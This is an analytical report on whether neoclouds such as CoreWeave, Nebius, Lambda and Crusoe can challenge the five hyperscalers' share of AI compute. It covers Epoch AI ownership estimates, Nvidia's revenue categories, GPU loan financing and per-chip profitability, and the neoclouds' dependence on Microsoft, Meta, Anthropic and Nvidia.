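# Can neoclouds and new entrants break the hyperscalers' dominance of AI compute?

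## What are neoclouds, and how much AI compute do the hyperscalers hold?

Training and running AI models takes large numbers of specialised chips in data centres that can power and cool them. This capacity is called compute. Most of the chips are GPUs (graphics processing units), and Nvidia makes most of those. Five American companies, usually called hyperscalers, own most of the world's AI compute: Amazon, Google (with its parent, Alphabet), Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. All except Meta run cloud businesses, which rent computing capacity to other companies.

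Frontier labs, which develop the most capable AI models, are among the hyperscalers' biggest customers. OpenAI and Anthropic own very few chips and rent nearly all the computing power they use. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs mainly use their parent companies' chips. Since about 2023, a newer kind of cloud company, the neocloud, has competed with the hyperscalers for this business. Neoclouds make most of their money by renting out AI chips, and they have no search engine, office software or online shop to help pay for them.

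### The main neoclouds

CoreWeave is the largest neocloud by a wide margin. It began in 2017 as a cryptocurrency miner in New Jersey, later started renting its GPUs to customers, and went public in March 2025. It ended that year with 850 megawatts (MW) of capacity in operation, and Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, estimates that it has about 520,000 GPUs. CoreWeave expects to reach about 1.7 gigawatts (GW) by the end of 2026.

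Lambda, founded in 2012, sold workstations and servers to machine-learning researchers before it began renting out GPUs. Nebius, an Amsterdam company, sells GPU capacity and the software to run it. It was the parent company of Yandex, the Russian search engine, until it sold its Russian business in 2024. Each has a small fraction of CoreWeave's revenue.

Crusoe started in 2018 by mining bitcoin with natural gas that oil producers would otherwise have burned off at the well. It rents out GPUs but is best known for building data centres for others, including the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas. Epoch AI found no readily available figure for the number of chips Crusoe itself owns. Nscale, the youngest of the five, grew out of a cryptocurrency-mining business and launched in London in 2024. It builds data centres in Europe and elsewhere and rents out the GPUs inside them.

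In the *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) of Nvidia, the neoclouds' main supplier, finance chief Colette Kress put neoclouds' installed capacity at about 3 GW at the end of 2025 and expected 8 GW by the end of 2026. CoreWeave often cites a third-party estimate that it is bigger than the next 15 American and European neoclouds combined, which is somewhat hard to reconcile with Kress's figure. CoreWeave accounts for only 0.85 GW of the 3 GW, so both estimates can be right only if much of the rest is in other regions or belongs to very small firms, or if the two counts use different measures of power.

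The newcomer xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and now part of SpaceX, instead built its own data centres to train its models.

### Owning, renting and using

At Abilene, Crusoe and the investment firm Blue Owl own the site or have a stake in it, Oracle reportedly buys all the chips, and OpenAI uses them. Which company "has" the compute depends on whether that means owning the site, buying the chips or using them. Epoch AI counts chips under the cloud company that provides them, so it assigns Abilene's to Oracle. Microsoft rents capacity from neoclouds and passes it on to its own customers, and Meta has signed contracts to rent from CoreWeave. In those cases, a neocloud owns the chips and a hyperscaler decides how they are used.

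"Breaking the hyperscalers' dominance" could therefore mean three things. It could mean that the five hyperscalers own a falling share of the world's compute, which is the easiest of the three to measure. It could mean that large buyers have a real choice because other companies can supply the capacity they need on comparable terms. Or it could mean that someone outside the five controls compute, and no hyperscaler can override that control as the owner, the landlord or the customer whose contract keeps the data centre solvent.

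Ownership, control and bargaining power can change independently. A neocloud that leases all its chips to Microsoft lowers the hyperscalers' share of ownership without giving anyone else control. And a lab might win much better terms from a hyperscaler by threatening to move to CoreWeave, even if CoreWeave never owned more than a few per cent of the world's chips.

### The stock of compute at the end of 2025

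Epoch AI estimates that the share of the world's AI compute owned by the five hyperscalers rose from 63% in the first quarter of 2024 to 71% in the fourth quarter of 2025. Its series stops there because the figures for the first quarter of 2026 were not yet final.

The unit of compute here is the H100-equivalent. Epoch AI divides a chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by the figure for Nvidia's H100 GPU, then multiplies by the number of chips. One of Google's latest TPUs counts as about 2.3 H100s. By the end of 2025 vendors had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s worldwide.

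Google alone held about 5 million, a quarter of the total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Almost 4 million of that was in TPUs, the chips Google designs for itself. Amazon also has a custom chip, Trainium, but Nvidia still supplied most of the compute that Amazon and the other three had acquired.

CoreWeave's 520,000 GPUs are equivalent to about 852,000 H100s, or 4% of the world's AI compute. The company grew from 53,000 GPUs at the end of 2023 to 250,000 a year later, and its compute more than tripled in 2025. But the world's stock also roughly tripled that year, so CoreWeave's share barely grew.

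As a rough estimate, neoclouds together would have about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, or 14% of the world total, if the 3 GW that Nvidia attributes to them held as many chips per megawatt as CoreWeave, which had about 920 H100-equivalents running for each. This is probably too high, since smaller operators are likely to run older chips and Nvidia may be counting the power for cooling as well as for servers. Epoch AI's figures suggest a similar share, though. Roughly a quarter of Nvidia's compute is left after counting the hyperscalers, xAI, CoreWeave and Chinese customers, and Epoch AI thinks neoclouds may own most of it.

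The 71% is an estimate, because nobody publishes a register of chips. Epoch AI uses vendors' revenue and average prices to estimate how many chips exist, then divides them among owners using Nvidia's remarks to investors, analysts' estimates and the hyperscalers' capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as chips and buildings). It estimates that in 2025 Microsoft accounted for about 21% of Nvidia's data centre revenue, Meta 13%, Amazon and Google about 9% each, and Oracle 7–8%. These individual shares rely heavily on analysts' work from 2024. The combined share is more reliable, because Nvidia has said several times that its largest customers account for about half of data centre sales. A fuller breakdown that Nvidia published later puts hyperscale customers at 54.5% for the year to January 2026, a few points below Epoch AI's combined share.

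The estimates are still imperfect, partly because the unit measures rated speed and real performance varies with the work. Vendors also record a sale when they deliver to a server assembler, weeks or months before anyone switches the machine on. Epoch AI counts jointly owned data centres as belonging to the technology company involved, which simplifies counting but gives little indication of who could take control in a default.

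Use looks different from ownership. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five frontier labs had at their disposal in December 2025 for research, training and serving users:

| Lab | Compute in use (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
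| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta |
| xAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | xAI |

OpenAI's figure is the best supported because the company has disclosed its power capacity, which grew from 0.2 GW in late 2023 to 0.6 GW a year later and had reached 1.9 GW when 2025 ended. The ranges for DeepMind and Meta are wide because those companies reveal little about how they allocate chips internally.

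Together the five labs used about 6 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) assumes that about 16 million of the 20 million sold were running by then, which would put the labs' share a little under 40%. Much of the rest went to recommender systems, smaller developers and other kinds of AI. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing power has been growing faster than the world's total. OpenAI's quadrupled in 2025 while the total tripled, so suppliers that win these two customers will tend to gain share.

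### New sales in 2026

Nvidia's sales figures are more recent and more favourable to the newcomers. Its data centre revenue was $107.6 billion in the quarter to 25 October 2026. The filing summary in secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) divides this into $60.1 billion from "hyperscale" customers and $47.5 billion, or 44%, from "AI clouds, industrial and enterprise".

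The non-hyperscale share was 52% in the spring of 2024, 31% in the quarter to October 2025 and 45% in the quarter to July 2026, according to Nvidia's quarterly figures. The fall fits Epoch AI's finding that the hyperscalers gained ground up to the end of 2025, and the recovery suggests that they have since stopped gaining, at least in Nvidia chips. Kress had expected non-hyperscale customers to drive growth in the quarter to October 2026, but hyperscale sales rose 23% on the previous quarter and other sales rose 18%, so the recovery may already have ended.

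Nvidia's category includes more than neoclouds, so its 44% is not the neoclouds' share of new compute. The category also covers state-backed national projects, many of which run through regional neoclouds, and companies that install chips on their own premises. Kress said that sales to such companies over twelve months came to $8 billion in the car industry and $7 billion in finance, manufacturing and health care, together about 14% of the category's revenue over that period. The venture capitalist Tunguz (2026), in *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals*, comes close to treating the 44% as the neoclouds' share when he describes the category's $47.5 billion as sales to neoclouds and frontier labs.

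In August 2026 Nvidia reclassified one company as hyperscale, citing a change in its business model, and revised the earlier quarters to match. For the quarter to January 2026, this moved $8.4 billion of revenue into the hyperscale category and cut the non-hyperscale share from 46% to 32%. Nvidia did not name the company. Channelchek's *Nvidia's Quiet Growth Engine Is Now Orbiting the Earth* reports that Gene Munster of Deepwater Asset Management thinks it is SpaceX. According to Benzinga (2026), he put SpaceX at about 3% of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to April, or some $2.4 billion, which is less than half of the $5.2 billion that Nvidia moved for that quarter. If he is right, Nvidia now counts one of the newcomers as hyperscale.

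The largest correction is for custom chips. Nvidia's sales cannot include Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium, and nearly all of those belong to the companies that designed them. Epoch AI's data allow a rough adjustment:

- Hyperscalers pay perhaps 5–10% less per server than neoclouds do, so they get more chips for each dollar. Allowing for that brings the non-hyperscale share of Nvidia's new chips down from 44% to about 42%.
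- At the end of 2025 the world's stock included almost 4 million H100-equivalents in TPUs and at least 500,000 in Trainium chips, against about 15.5 million of everything else. That is 29 units of custom chips for every 100 others. If new sales have the same mix, 42% of Nvidia's chips becomes about 33% of all new compute.
- Taking out the 14% that went to carmakers, banks and other firms for their own premises leaves about 28%.

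Neoclouds, national projects, independent labs and smaller buyers were together acquiring somewhat more than a quarter of new compute in autumn 2026. SpaceX would add about four percentage points, based on Munster's estimate that it accounts for 5% of Nvidia's revenue.

The estimate's weakest assumption is the mix of chips. Some analysts forecast more than 4 million TPUs in 2026, twice the yearly deliveries of 2024 and 2025, and if custom chips are growing faster than Nvidia's, 28% is too high. Anthropic's $21 billion order of TPUs, perhaps 10–20% of the year's production, has a smaller effect in the opposite direction because Anthropic, not Google, will own those chips. Even with a wide margin of error, the neoclouds' share of new compute looks well above the roughly 14% of existing compute they held a year earlier, so they are gaining on the five hyperscalers but remain far behind.

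Neoclouds also get the newest equipment early. The first customers to receive Vera Rubin, Nvidia's latest system, included CoreWeave and Nebius as well as Google, Microsoft and Oracle. A buyer looking for an alternative supplier may care more about early access than market share.

### Spending plans and forecasts

The hyperscalers still spend far more than the neoclouds. CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, relies heavily on borrowed money and plans capital expenditure of $37–39 billion in 2026. According to figures Fortune gathered in October 2026, Amazon plans to spend about $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. Together that is roughly $740 billion, about 19 times CoreWeave's planned spending. This somewhat overstates the gap in AI spending, because nearly all of CoreWeave's money goes on AI capacity, while the hyperscalers' totals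 include spending unrelated to AI (a large minority of Amazon's goes on warehouses and other retail infrastructure). Nvidia expects these four companies and Oracle to spend a combined total of nearly $800 billion in 2026 and $1.3 trillion in 2027.

Gartner, a market research firm, forecasts that neoclouds will take 20% of a $267 billion market for AI cloud services by 2030. That would be well under 20% of the world's AI compute, because the cloud market includes only capacity sold to customers. It leaves out Meta's own fleet, since Meta has no cloud division, and the roughly half of Google's machine-learning compute that does not go to Google Cloud.

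Gartner's dollar figure also looks low already. Twenty per cent of $267 billion is about $53 billion a year, and OpenAI alone has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. Either Gartner defines the market very narrowly or demand has grown faster than it forecast.

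## Can neoclouds earn enough to pay for their growth?

A neocloud buys GPUs mostly with borrowed money, rents them out, and has to repay its lenders before the chips lose their value. It can keep growing only if the rent covers the loans or someone will put in more money.

### From contract to repaid loan

A large deal usually begins with a take-or-pay contract, in which a customer agrees to pay for several years of reserved capacity even if it goes unused. The neocloud then borrows against those promised payments and the GPUs it will buy.

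CoreWeave (2026) describes a typical loan, for up to $8.5 billion, in its filing for the first quarter of 2026. A subsidiary borrows the money in stages, buys the equipment and pledges nearly everything it owns to the lenders. The loan's size depends on the cost of the equipment and how comfortably the expected income covers the repayments. The subsidiary must also keep about three months of interest, repayments and operating costs in reserve. If it defaults, the lenders can take its assets but, with a few exceptions, have no claim on the rest of CoreWeave.

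Most of CoreWeave's debt lacks that protection. *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that the company as a whole is liable for $41.6 billion of the $46.9 billion it owed at the end of September 2026. Trouble at a few large sites could therefore threaten the whole company.

The neocloud also needs a building with power, and its commitments there last much longer than the chips. One of CoreWeave's leases on data centre equipment runs for 14 years at an implied interest rate of 13%. If GPUs last four to six years, CoreWeave will have to replace the chips at that site at least twice before the lease ends. It also lent the site's developer about $300 million to buy critical equipment.

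A late site is costly at this stage because the customer pays no rent until it has working GPUs, while interest and lease costs continue. Fortune (2025) reported that in November 2025 a developer's delay forced CoreWeave to lower its revenue forecast for the year, although the customer accepted a new delivery schedule. Lenders may be less flexible. Under the $8.5 billion loan, repayments for a site that misses its deadline start on a separate date, so the first can fall due before any rent arrives. CoreWeave still has a lot to deliver. At the end of September, it had contracts for more than 4.6 GW of power and was using just over 1.7 GW.

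Once the GPUs are running, the neocloud collects rent and pays down the loan. Repayments on the $8.5 billion loan start by mid-2027 and end in March 2032. A take-or-pay contract protects the neocloud if the customer no longer needs the capacity, but not if the customer runs out of money. The neocloud then has to find a new tenant at the market price, while its loan payments stay the same. Falling rents take longer to reduce its income, because GPUs under contract keep earning the agreed price until the contract ends. Chips on short rentals are affected sooner.

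### The profit on one GPU

The yearly profit on a GPU is the hours rented times the hourly price, minus running costs, depreciation and interest. Depreciation spreads the purchase price over the years the owner expects to use the chip. In its more detailed cost-of-ownership models, SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, adds up the cost of servers, networking, storage, data centre space, electricity and capital, and expresses the total per GPU-hour so that it can be compared with the rental price.

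In the example below, a GPU costs $50,000 including its share of the server and network, and customers rent it for 90% of the year at $2.50 an hour. Running costs are $4,000 a year, and the debt on the GPU averages $25,000 over its life. These figures are round and illustrative, but the interest rates are realistic. CoreWeave was paying 9% on two of its chip-backed loans in March 2026, and yields on some of its bonds passed 16% that autumn.

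| Per GPU, per year | Six-year life, 9% interest | Four-year life, 16% interest |
|---|---|---|
| Rent (7,884 hours at $2.50) | $19,710 | $19,710 |
| Running costs | –$4,000 | –$4,000 |
| Depreciation | –$8,333 | –$12,500 |
| Interest | –$2,250 | –$4,000 |
| **Profit or loss** | **$5,127** | **–$790** |

The price is close to what CoreWeave seems to earn. CoreWeave expects to end 2026 with annualised revenue of $20–21 billion and more than 1.85 GW in operation, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026). If it still has about 610 GPUs per megawatt, as it did at the end of 2025, that revenue comes to roughly $18,000 per GPU a year, or $2.30 an hour at 90% utilisation. Newer GPUs draw more power, so CoreWeave probably has fewer per megawatt and earns more from each.

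The chip's useful life affects annual costs more than the interest rate does. Shortening it from six years to four adds $4,167 a year, while raising the interest rate from 9% to 16% adds $1,750. The break-even price is $1.85 an hour in the better case and $2.60 in the worse one. In the better case, rents could fall by about a quarter before a neocloud stopped making a profit.

Recovering the $50,000 also takes a little over three years of rent after running costs, even before interest. Most of the profit comes after that, when the customer's original contract may have ended.

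### How long GPUs keep their value

Owners disagree about how many years they should depreciate servers over. CoreWeave uses six years. Amazon cut the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five in 2025, citing the pace of AI development. Nebius was using four years at the time. The investor Michael Burry argued in November 2025 that hyperscalers were overstating their profits by assuming long lives for equipment with a product cycle of two or three years. With a three-year life, the GPU in the example would lose about $3,200 a year even at 9% interest.

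The recent evidence favours the longer estimates. CoreWeave told analysts that it had rented out Nvidia's older Ampere and Hopper chips for 30–50% more in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second. In August, chief executive Michael Intrator had said that older chips were renting at prices last seen years earlier (Fortune, 2026). Nvidia launched Ampere in 2020, so the oldest of the chips still being rented are about six years old.

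But CoreWeave has an interest in this argument, and Global Data Center Hub points out that the company's prices come from remarks on a call, not a published price index. The prices also reflect a shortage. They are good evidence that a chip bought in 2020 was worth keeping for six years, but weaker evidence about one bought in 2026, because supply may be plentiful by the time that chip is old.

The availability of power may end up determining when owners retire a chip. Once the loan is repaid, the GPU in the example covers its running costs at any price above about 50 cents an hour, so its owner has a strong reason to keep it on. A shortage of chips also keeps old ones in use longer. But if the owner can't get more electricity, an old GPU takes up power that a new one could use to do far more work, so a power shortage can lead owners to retire old chips sooner.

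### CoreWeave's third quarter of 2026

CoreWeave's results show both strong demand and the cost of meeting it:

| | Q3 2025 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.37 billion | $2.58 billion | $3.66 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin | 15.9% | 5.0% | 10.4% |
| Net interest | $310 million | $640 million | $846 million |
| Net interest as a share of revenue | 23% | 25% | 23% |
| Net loss | $110 million | $626 million | $709 million |

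The company reported operating income of $207 million after three quarterly losses. Its adjusted operating income, which excludes share-based pay, was $379 million, less than half its interest expense. Its backlog, or contracted future revenue, rose from $104 billion to $132.5 billion in three months.

Some of the improvement came from price rises. CoreWeave's managers said prices rose about 25% across its products in July and another 10% later in the quarter. These increases can't apply to most of the existing fleet, because long contracts fix the price. The managers said short-term contracts helped the margin, but those contracts are also the most exposed if the shortage ends.

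CoreWeave's average interest rate is only 7.9%, so the rate alone doesn't explain the size of its interest bill. Its debt more than doubled in the first nine months of 2026, from $21.6 billion to $46.9 billion, and its operating capacity doubled too. Most of the loans are new, so CoreWeave has repaid little of them, and it spent some of the money on equipment that isn't running yet. At the same 610 GPUs per megawatt, it paid interest at an annual rate of about $3,500 per running GPU. The $1.05–1.15 billion of interest it expects in the fourth quarter works out at about $4,000, as in the worse case above.

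CoreWeave's interest expense exceeded its adjusted operating income by $467 million in the third quarter, and the company's guidance implies that the gap will narrow to about $300 million in the fourth. Optimists can reasonably call this gap a cost of growth that will shrink as CoreWeave repays its loans. To close it at the revenue CoreWeave expects by the end of the year, the adjusted operating margin would have to double to about 21%. Meanwhile, CoreWeave has to keep borrowing, because it must build tens of billions of dollars of new capacity to earn the revenue in its backlog.

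### The October sell-off and customer prepayments

In October 2026 investors began to doubt that CoreWeave could keep borrowing. Its shares fell more than 40% in about a month as rising interest rates made money harder to raise, and yields on some of its bonds passed 16% (Wheatley, 2026, *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat*). Shares in other neoclouds also fell. In *Neocloud Shakeout Looms, and Nvidia Has a Lot to Lose*, The Information asked how many of these companies the market could support.

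A 16% yield is roughly what CoreWeave would have to pay on new bonds. It doesn't raise the interest on bonds the company has already sold, which is about 10% for most of them. Finance chief Nitin Agrawal told analysts in November that, at current yields, CoreWeave did not intend to issue more unsecured debt at the parent company through 2027.

Loans backed by customers' contracts are much cheaper, apparently because lenders trust the customers' promises far more than CoreWeave's. CoreWeave's oldest chip-backed loan costs 15%, but the one from March 2026 costs 7%. *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company was planning another in November, and that early talks pointed to a yield of 7–7.5%, about half what its junk bonds pay.

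CoreWeave is also asking customers to pay earlier, before they receive the capacity they ordered. In the third quarter, these prepayments added $2.13 billion to its cash. Its operations brought in $1.98 billion including the prepayments, so without them its operations would have used cash. It spent $9.44 billion on equipment. That left free cash flow, the cash from operations minus capital spending, at –$7.5 billion, compared with –$5.7 billion in the second quarter and –$4.7 billion in the first.

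CoreWeave expects about $9 billion more in prepayments and deposits in the three months after its November results, which is more than the third quarter's cash shortfall. Over $3 billion of it relates to equipment that is already running. Intrator said that customers and hardware partners such as Nvidia would provide most of the capital the company needs in 2027.

The prepayments are good evidence of GPU scarcity, since few customers would pay so far ahead if they could easily get GPUs elsewhere. They are also probably cheaper than debt, unless CoreWeave is giving discounts it hasn't disclosed. But they only bring forward cash that would have arrived later. When CoreWeave delivers the prepaid service, it will record the revenue without receiving any more cash, and it will still have to repay its equipment loans. To keep building at the same pace, it will need new prepayments or more willing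 lenders.

### Competing with the hyperscalers

Hyperscalers have traditionally paid for data centres with operating cash from their profitable businesses. But The Next Web reported in October 2026 that the building boom had pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow. Both companies can still borrow against their profits from search and advertising.

Cheaper borrowing gives hyperscalers a moderate cost advantage. A hyperscaler paying 5% on the $25,000 of debt in the earlier example would save $1,000 a year compared with a neocloud paying 9%, or about 13 cents per rented hour. Compared with a neocloud paying 16%, it would save 35 cents per rented hour. Hyperscalers also get discounts on Nvidia's chips, and some have their own chips.

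Neoclouds are nonetheless often cheaper for customers. Gartner (2026) said in June that they offered better performance on AI work, more flexible deployment and stronger guarantees that data would stay in a particular country, "often at a more competitive price point". A company with higher costs can charge less only by accepting a lower margin or running a leaner operation. The price advantage is therefore fragile, because hyperscalers could afford to cut their own prices if they had spare capacity, although they have little reason to do so at the moment.

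The best neoclouds have a firmer advantage in running large GPU clusters. For its ClusterMAX ratings, SemiAnalysis tests cloud companies on criteria including reliability, networking, storage, security and support. CoreWeave has twice been the only company in the top tier, as its *2025 Annual Report* notes. Both 2025 editions put Microsoft and Oracle one tier down, alongside Nebius and Crusoe, and ranked Amazon and Google lower. Many smaller neoclouds scored much worse, so a buyer can't assume that a neocloud will be more reliable than a hyperscaler.

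Hyperscalers are stronger when a customer needs more than GPUs. Businesses that run AI agents also want databases, ordinary processors and a network that works the same way in every region. *Global cloud availability sets neocloud platforms apart* (Stevens, 2026) reports that Kevin Cochrane of Vultr, a cloud company that competes with neoclouds, describes many of their data centres as unconnected "islands" built quickly for individual contracts. Vultr sells an alternative, but the description fits a business that borrows against one large contract at a time. These gaps matter less to a frontier lab, which mostly wants very large clusters and writes much of its own software.

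### Listings and consolidation

Lambda and Nscale are preparing to list their shares, and each can show investors a large new contract with Anthropic. *Despite record AI growth, neoclouds' finances are under pressure* (Gibson, 2026) reports that Nebius, which is already listed, and CoreWeave both more than doubled their revenue in their latest results. Martina Raveni of the research firm GlobalData told Gibson's outlet that "a large revenue backlog is not cash", and that neoclouds may be unable to deliver it if lenders pull back. GlobalData expects successful listings to help the whole industry raise money, and failed ones to speed up mergers.

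The optimistic case is that customers have already ordered more compute than anyone can supply. Prices for old and new chips are rising, and CoreWeave's backlog is about ten times the revenue it expects in 2026. ABI Research forecasts that neoclouds will earn $250 billion a year from renting out GPUs by 2030. Gartner's June forecast implies about a fifth of that, but CoreWeave alone expects its annualized revenue to reach 40% of Gartner's figure by the end of 2026.

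The best-known pessimistic forecast also comes from Gartner. On 14 October, Gartner (2026) predicted that more than 80% of neoclouds would stop operating independently by 2030 because of cost pressure and the lack of a distinctive business model. That would include a neocloud that sold itself at a profit, but some reports say that 80% will fail, as in the headline of Scott (2026), *Gartner Predicts 80% Of Neocloud Companies Will Collapse By 2030*. Scott links the forecast to double-digit falls in neocloud shares, but worries about CoreWeave's debt were already pushing the shares down on the day the forecast came out.

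Gartner argues more broadly that AI revenue won't justify the industry's spending. *AI infrastructure spending* (Dina, 2026) reports Gartner's calculation that data centre owners need $8.5 trillion of revenue through 2030 to cover investment and financing costs and earn a 12% return. Gartner expects no more than $3.6 trillion, with less than half of AI revenue going to companies that own much infrastructure. If that is even roughly right, hyperscalers will suffer too, but they can absorb losses that would bankrupt a neocloud. The result depends heavily on the revenue forecast, which warrants caution because Gartner's estimate of the neocloud market appears low.

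Consolidation seems likely even if demand stays strong, because there are many small neoclouds and few have cheap funding. But CoreWeave is so much larger than most of its rivals that 80% of neoclouds could disappear without removing much of the capacity. Gartner's two forecasts are therefore compatible, since a few survivors could still hold a fifth of the market. The effect on the hyperscalers' share would depend on who buys the other companies' GPUs. Sales to another neocloud or an investment fund would keep the GPUs outside the five hyperscalers, while sales to Microsoft or Amazon would add to the hyperscalers' lead.

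## How independent are neoclouds of Microsoft, Nvidia and the AI labs?

A neocloud can own every chip in its data centres and still have little freedom over how to use them. A dominant customer can refuse to renew its contract, and a sole chip supplier can ration deliveries. A guarantor can decline to back the next building, and a large shareholder can influence how managers run the company. Four of the main neoclouds compare as follows:

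| | Largest known customers | Chips | Outside guarantees | Shareholders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta | Nvidia | Nvidia must buy some unsold capacity until 2032 | Nvidia has a large minority stake |
| Nebius | Microsoft, Meta | Nvidia | Meta must buy some unsold capacity | Nvidia invested $2 billion in 2026 |
| Lambda | Microsoft, Anthropic | Nvidia | Nvidia reportedly rents Lambda's GPUs | Nvidia has a minority stake |
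| Crusoe | Oracle (for OpenAI), Microsoft | Mostly Nvidia, some AMD | AMD reportedly backed a loan for its chips | Nvidia has a minority stake |

Shareholdings are probably the weakest source of influence over neoclouds. Nvidia owns a minority stake in each company, and CoreWeave's founders hold shares that carry ten votes each. Customers and guarantors have more power because a neocloud can't borrow much without them.

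### Microsoft's share of CoreWeave

Microsoft supplied 35% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2023 and 62% in 2024, according to the prospectus for CoreWeave's March 2025 listing. The share rose above 70% in the first half of 2025 and was about two-thirds for the full year. Microsoft reportedly used much of the capacity it rented to serve OpenAI.

Most of CoreWeave's large new contracts have come from other customers. OpenAI signed directly for up to $11.9 billion in March 2025 and had raised its commitment to $22.4 billion by September. Meta committed up to $14.2 billion that month and about $21 billion more in April 2026. Anthropic and the trading firm Jane Street also signed contracts that April.

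CoreWeave's backlog became less concentrated before its revenue did. In November 2025, chief executive Michael Intrator said that no customer accounted for more than about 35% of the backlog, compared with 85% at the start of that year. Microsoft's share of current revenue has probably fallen a lot since then too. Microsoft was paying CoreWeave about $860 million a quarter in mid-2025. At that rate, it would have supplied 24% of CoreWeave's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and at double that rate, 47%.

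CoreWeave is therefore much less dependent on Microsoft than it was when it listed, but part of the shift was to another hyperscaler. The rest was to OpenAI and Anthropic, which are growing fast but rely on outside investors. Taking them on has given CoreWeave more bargaining power, but they are more likely to default than Microsoft, which has one of the best credit ratings in the world.

### Contracts at the smaller neoclouds

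A single contract can transform a smaller company. In September 2025 Microsoft agreed to pay Nebius $17.4 billion, about 150 times Nebius's 2024 revenue, for capacity in New Jersey through 2031. Meta signed a $3 billion contract with Nebius in November.

Meta signed a larger contract with Nebius in March 2026. It committed $12 billion for dedicated capacity and agreed to buy up to $15 billion more that Nebius builds for other customers but can't sell. Nebius can use that promise to build for start-ups and ordinary businesses before they have signed anything, but if they don't buy the capacity, it goes to Meta, a hyperscaler.

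At Abilene, Crusoe is more like a landlord. It relies on rent from Oracle, and Oracle relies on OpenAI to pay for much of Oracle's expansion. In early 2026, Oracle and OpenAI reportedly dropped plans to expand the campus, and Crusoe soon announced 900 MW of new capacity there for Microsoft. A developer with land and power could evidently replace a tenant quickly, though the new tenant was also a hyperscaler.

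Anthropic's recent contracts are better evidence that neoclouds can do without the hyperscalers. Gibson reports GlobalData figures that put Anthropic's 2026 commitments at about $45 billion to Nscale and $35 billion to Lambda, a total equal to about 60% of CoreWeave's backlog. Both neoclouds had relied on Microsoft for their biggest earlier deals, and Anthropic gets most of its computing power from Amazon and Google, so the contracts make both the neoclouds and Anthropic less dependent on hyperscalers.

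But Lambda and Nscale are small, and Anthropic may come to dominate their revenue as Microsoft dominated CoreWeave's. Anthropic has more alternatives than either neocloud does, including capacity rented from SpaceX. If Anthropic ran short of money or found cheaper compute, either neocloud would struggle to find another customer of that size.

### Who gains when a hyperscaler rents from a neocloud?

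When Microsoft resells capacity it rents from a neocloud, as Epoch AI notes it does, the neocloud is arguably closer to a subcontractor than a competitor. The customers have a contract with Microsoft, use Microsoft's software and may never learn who owns the chips. Microsoft can expand faster than it can build, while the neocloud carries the debt and the risk that the chips lose value.

The effect on market share is noticeable but small. If Microsoft controlled two-thirds of CoreWeave's chips at the end of 2025, in line with its share of CoreWeave's revenue, it controlled the equivalent of about 570,000 H100s there, or just under 3% of the world's AI compute. Counting those chips as Microsoft's would raise the hyperscalers' share from 71% to about 74%. Meta's contracts and Microsoft's deals with other neoclouds would add more as that capacity comes into use.

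Neoclouds can reply that they own the equipment and that a customer's control ends when its contract does. CoreWeave used its early income from Microsoft to build an organisation that could win OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic as customers. When a contract ends, it can rent the chips to someone else, and in 2026 older chips were renting for more than they had a few months before.

The longer a hyperscaler reserves a GPU, the less time the neocloud has to rent it to someone else after the contract ends. If the contract runs five years and the chip lasts six, one year is left. The building and its power connection last far longer, so a neocloud's lasting independence comes mainly from controlling sites. That favours companies that own their sites over those, like CoreWeave, that lease much of their data centre space.

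The argument about reach is therefore strongest for the present. Hyperscalers control a good deal of the compute that neoclouds own today, but only through rental contracts. In a shortage, other buyers can outbid them when a contract ends, and in a glut the hyperscalers could leave.

### Nvidia as supplier and shareholder

More neoclouds depend on Nvidia than on any single customer. CoreWeave, Nebius and Lambda built their businesses on Nvidia's GPUs, and many customers write their software for those chips. Crusoe has bought some chips from AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs, but Nvidia still decides how soon most neoclouds get the latest equipment.

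Neoclouds can also reduce their dependence on Nvidia by accepting Google's backing, but this makes them more dependent on a hyperscaler. Google has guaranteed lease payments for Fluidstack, a neocloud, at data centres belonging to former bitcoin miners, which helps Google get its TPUs into buildings it doesn't own.

Nvidia also owns shares in several neoclouds. It owned part of CoreWeave before the company listed, and Sacra's *Nvidia backstop fuels CoreWeave expansion* reports that it invested a further $2 billion in January 2026, alongside a joint plan for more than 5 GW of data centres by 2030. Nvidia invested another $2 billion in Nebius in March 2026 and has smaller stakes in Lambda, Crusoe and Nscale.

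These investments are small next to what neoclouds spend. Even if CoreWeave had spent all $2 billion of Nvidia's January investment on Nvidia's chips, that would have covered about 5% of its planned capital expenditure for 2026. The money probably matters more because it signals to lenders that Nvidia wants CoreWeave to survive.

### Nvidia as tenant

Nvidia sometimes rents back chips it has sold to neoclouds. The Information reported in 2025 that Nvidia would pay Lambda about $1.5 billion over several years to rent 18,000 GPUs. Nvidia can use the rented chips for its own research, but the contracts also give neoclouds income to borrow against.

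In September 2025 Nvidia agreed to buy any capacity that CoreWeave couldn't sell, up to an initial value of $6.3 billion, until April 2032. Spread evenly, that is about $1 billion a year, or 5% of the annualised revenue CoreWeave expects at the end of 2026. The agreement would help at one or two troubled sites but could not replace the revenue from a customer the size of Meta.

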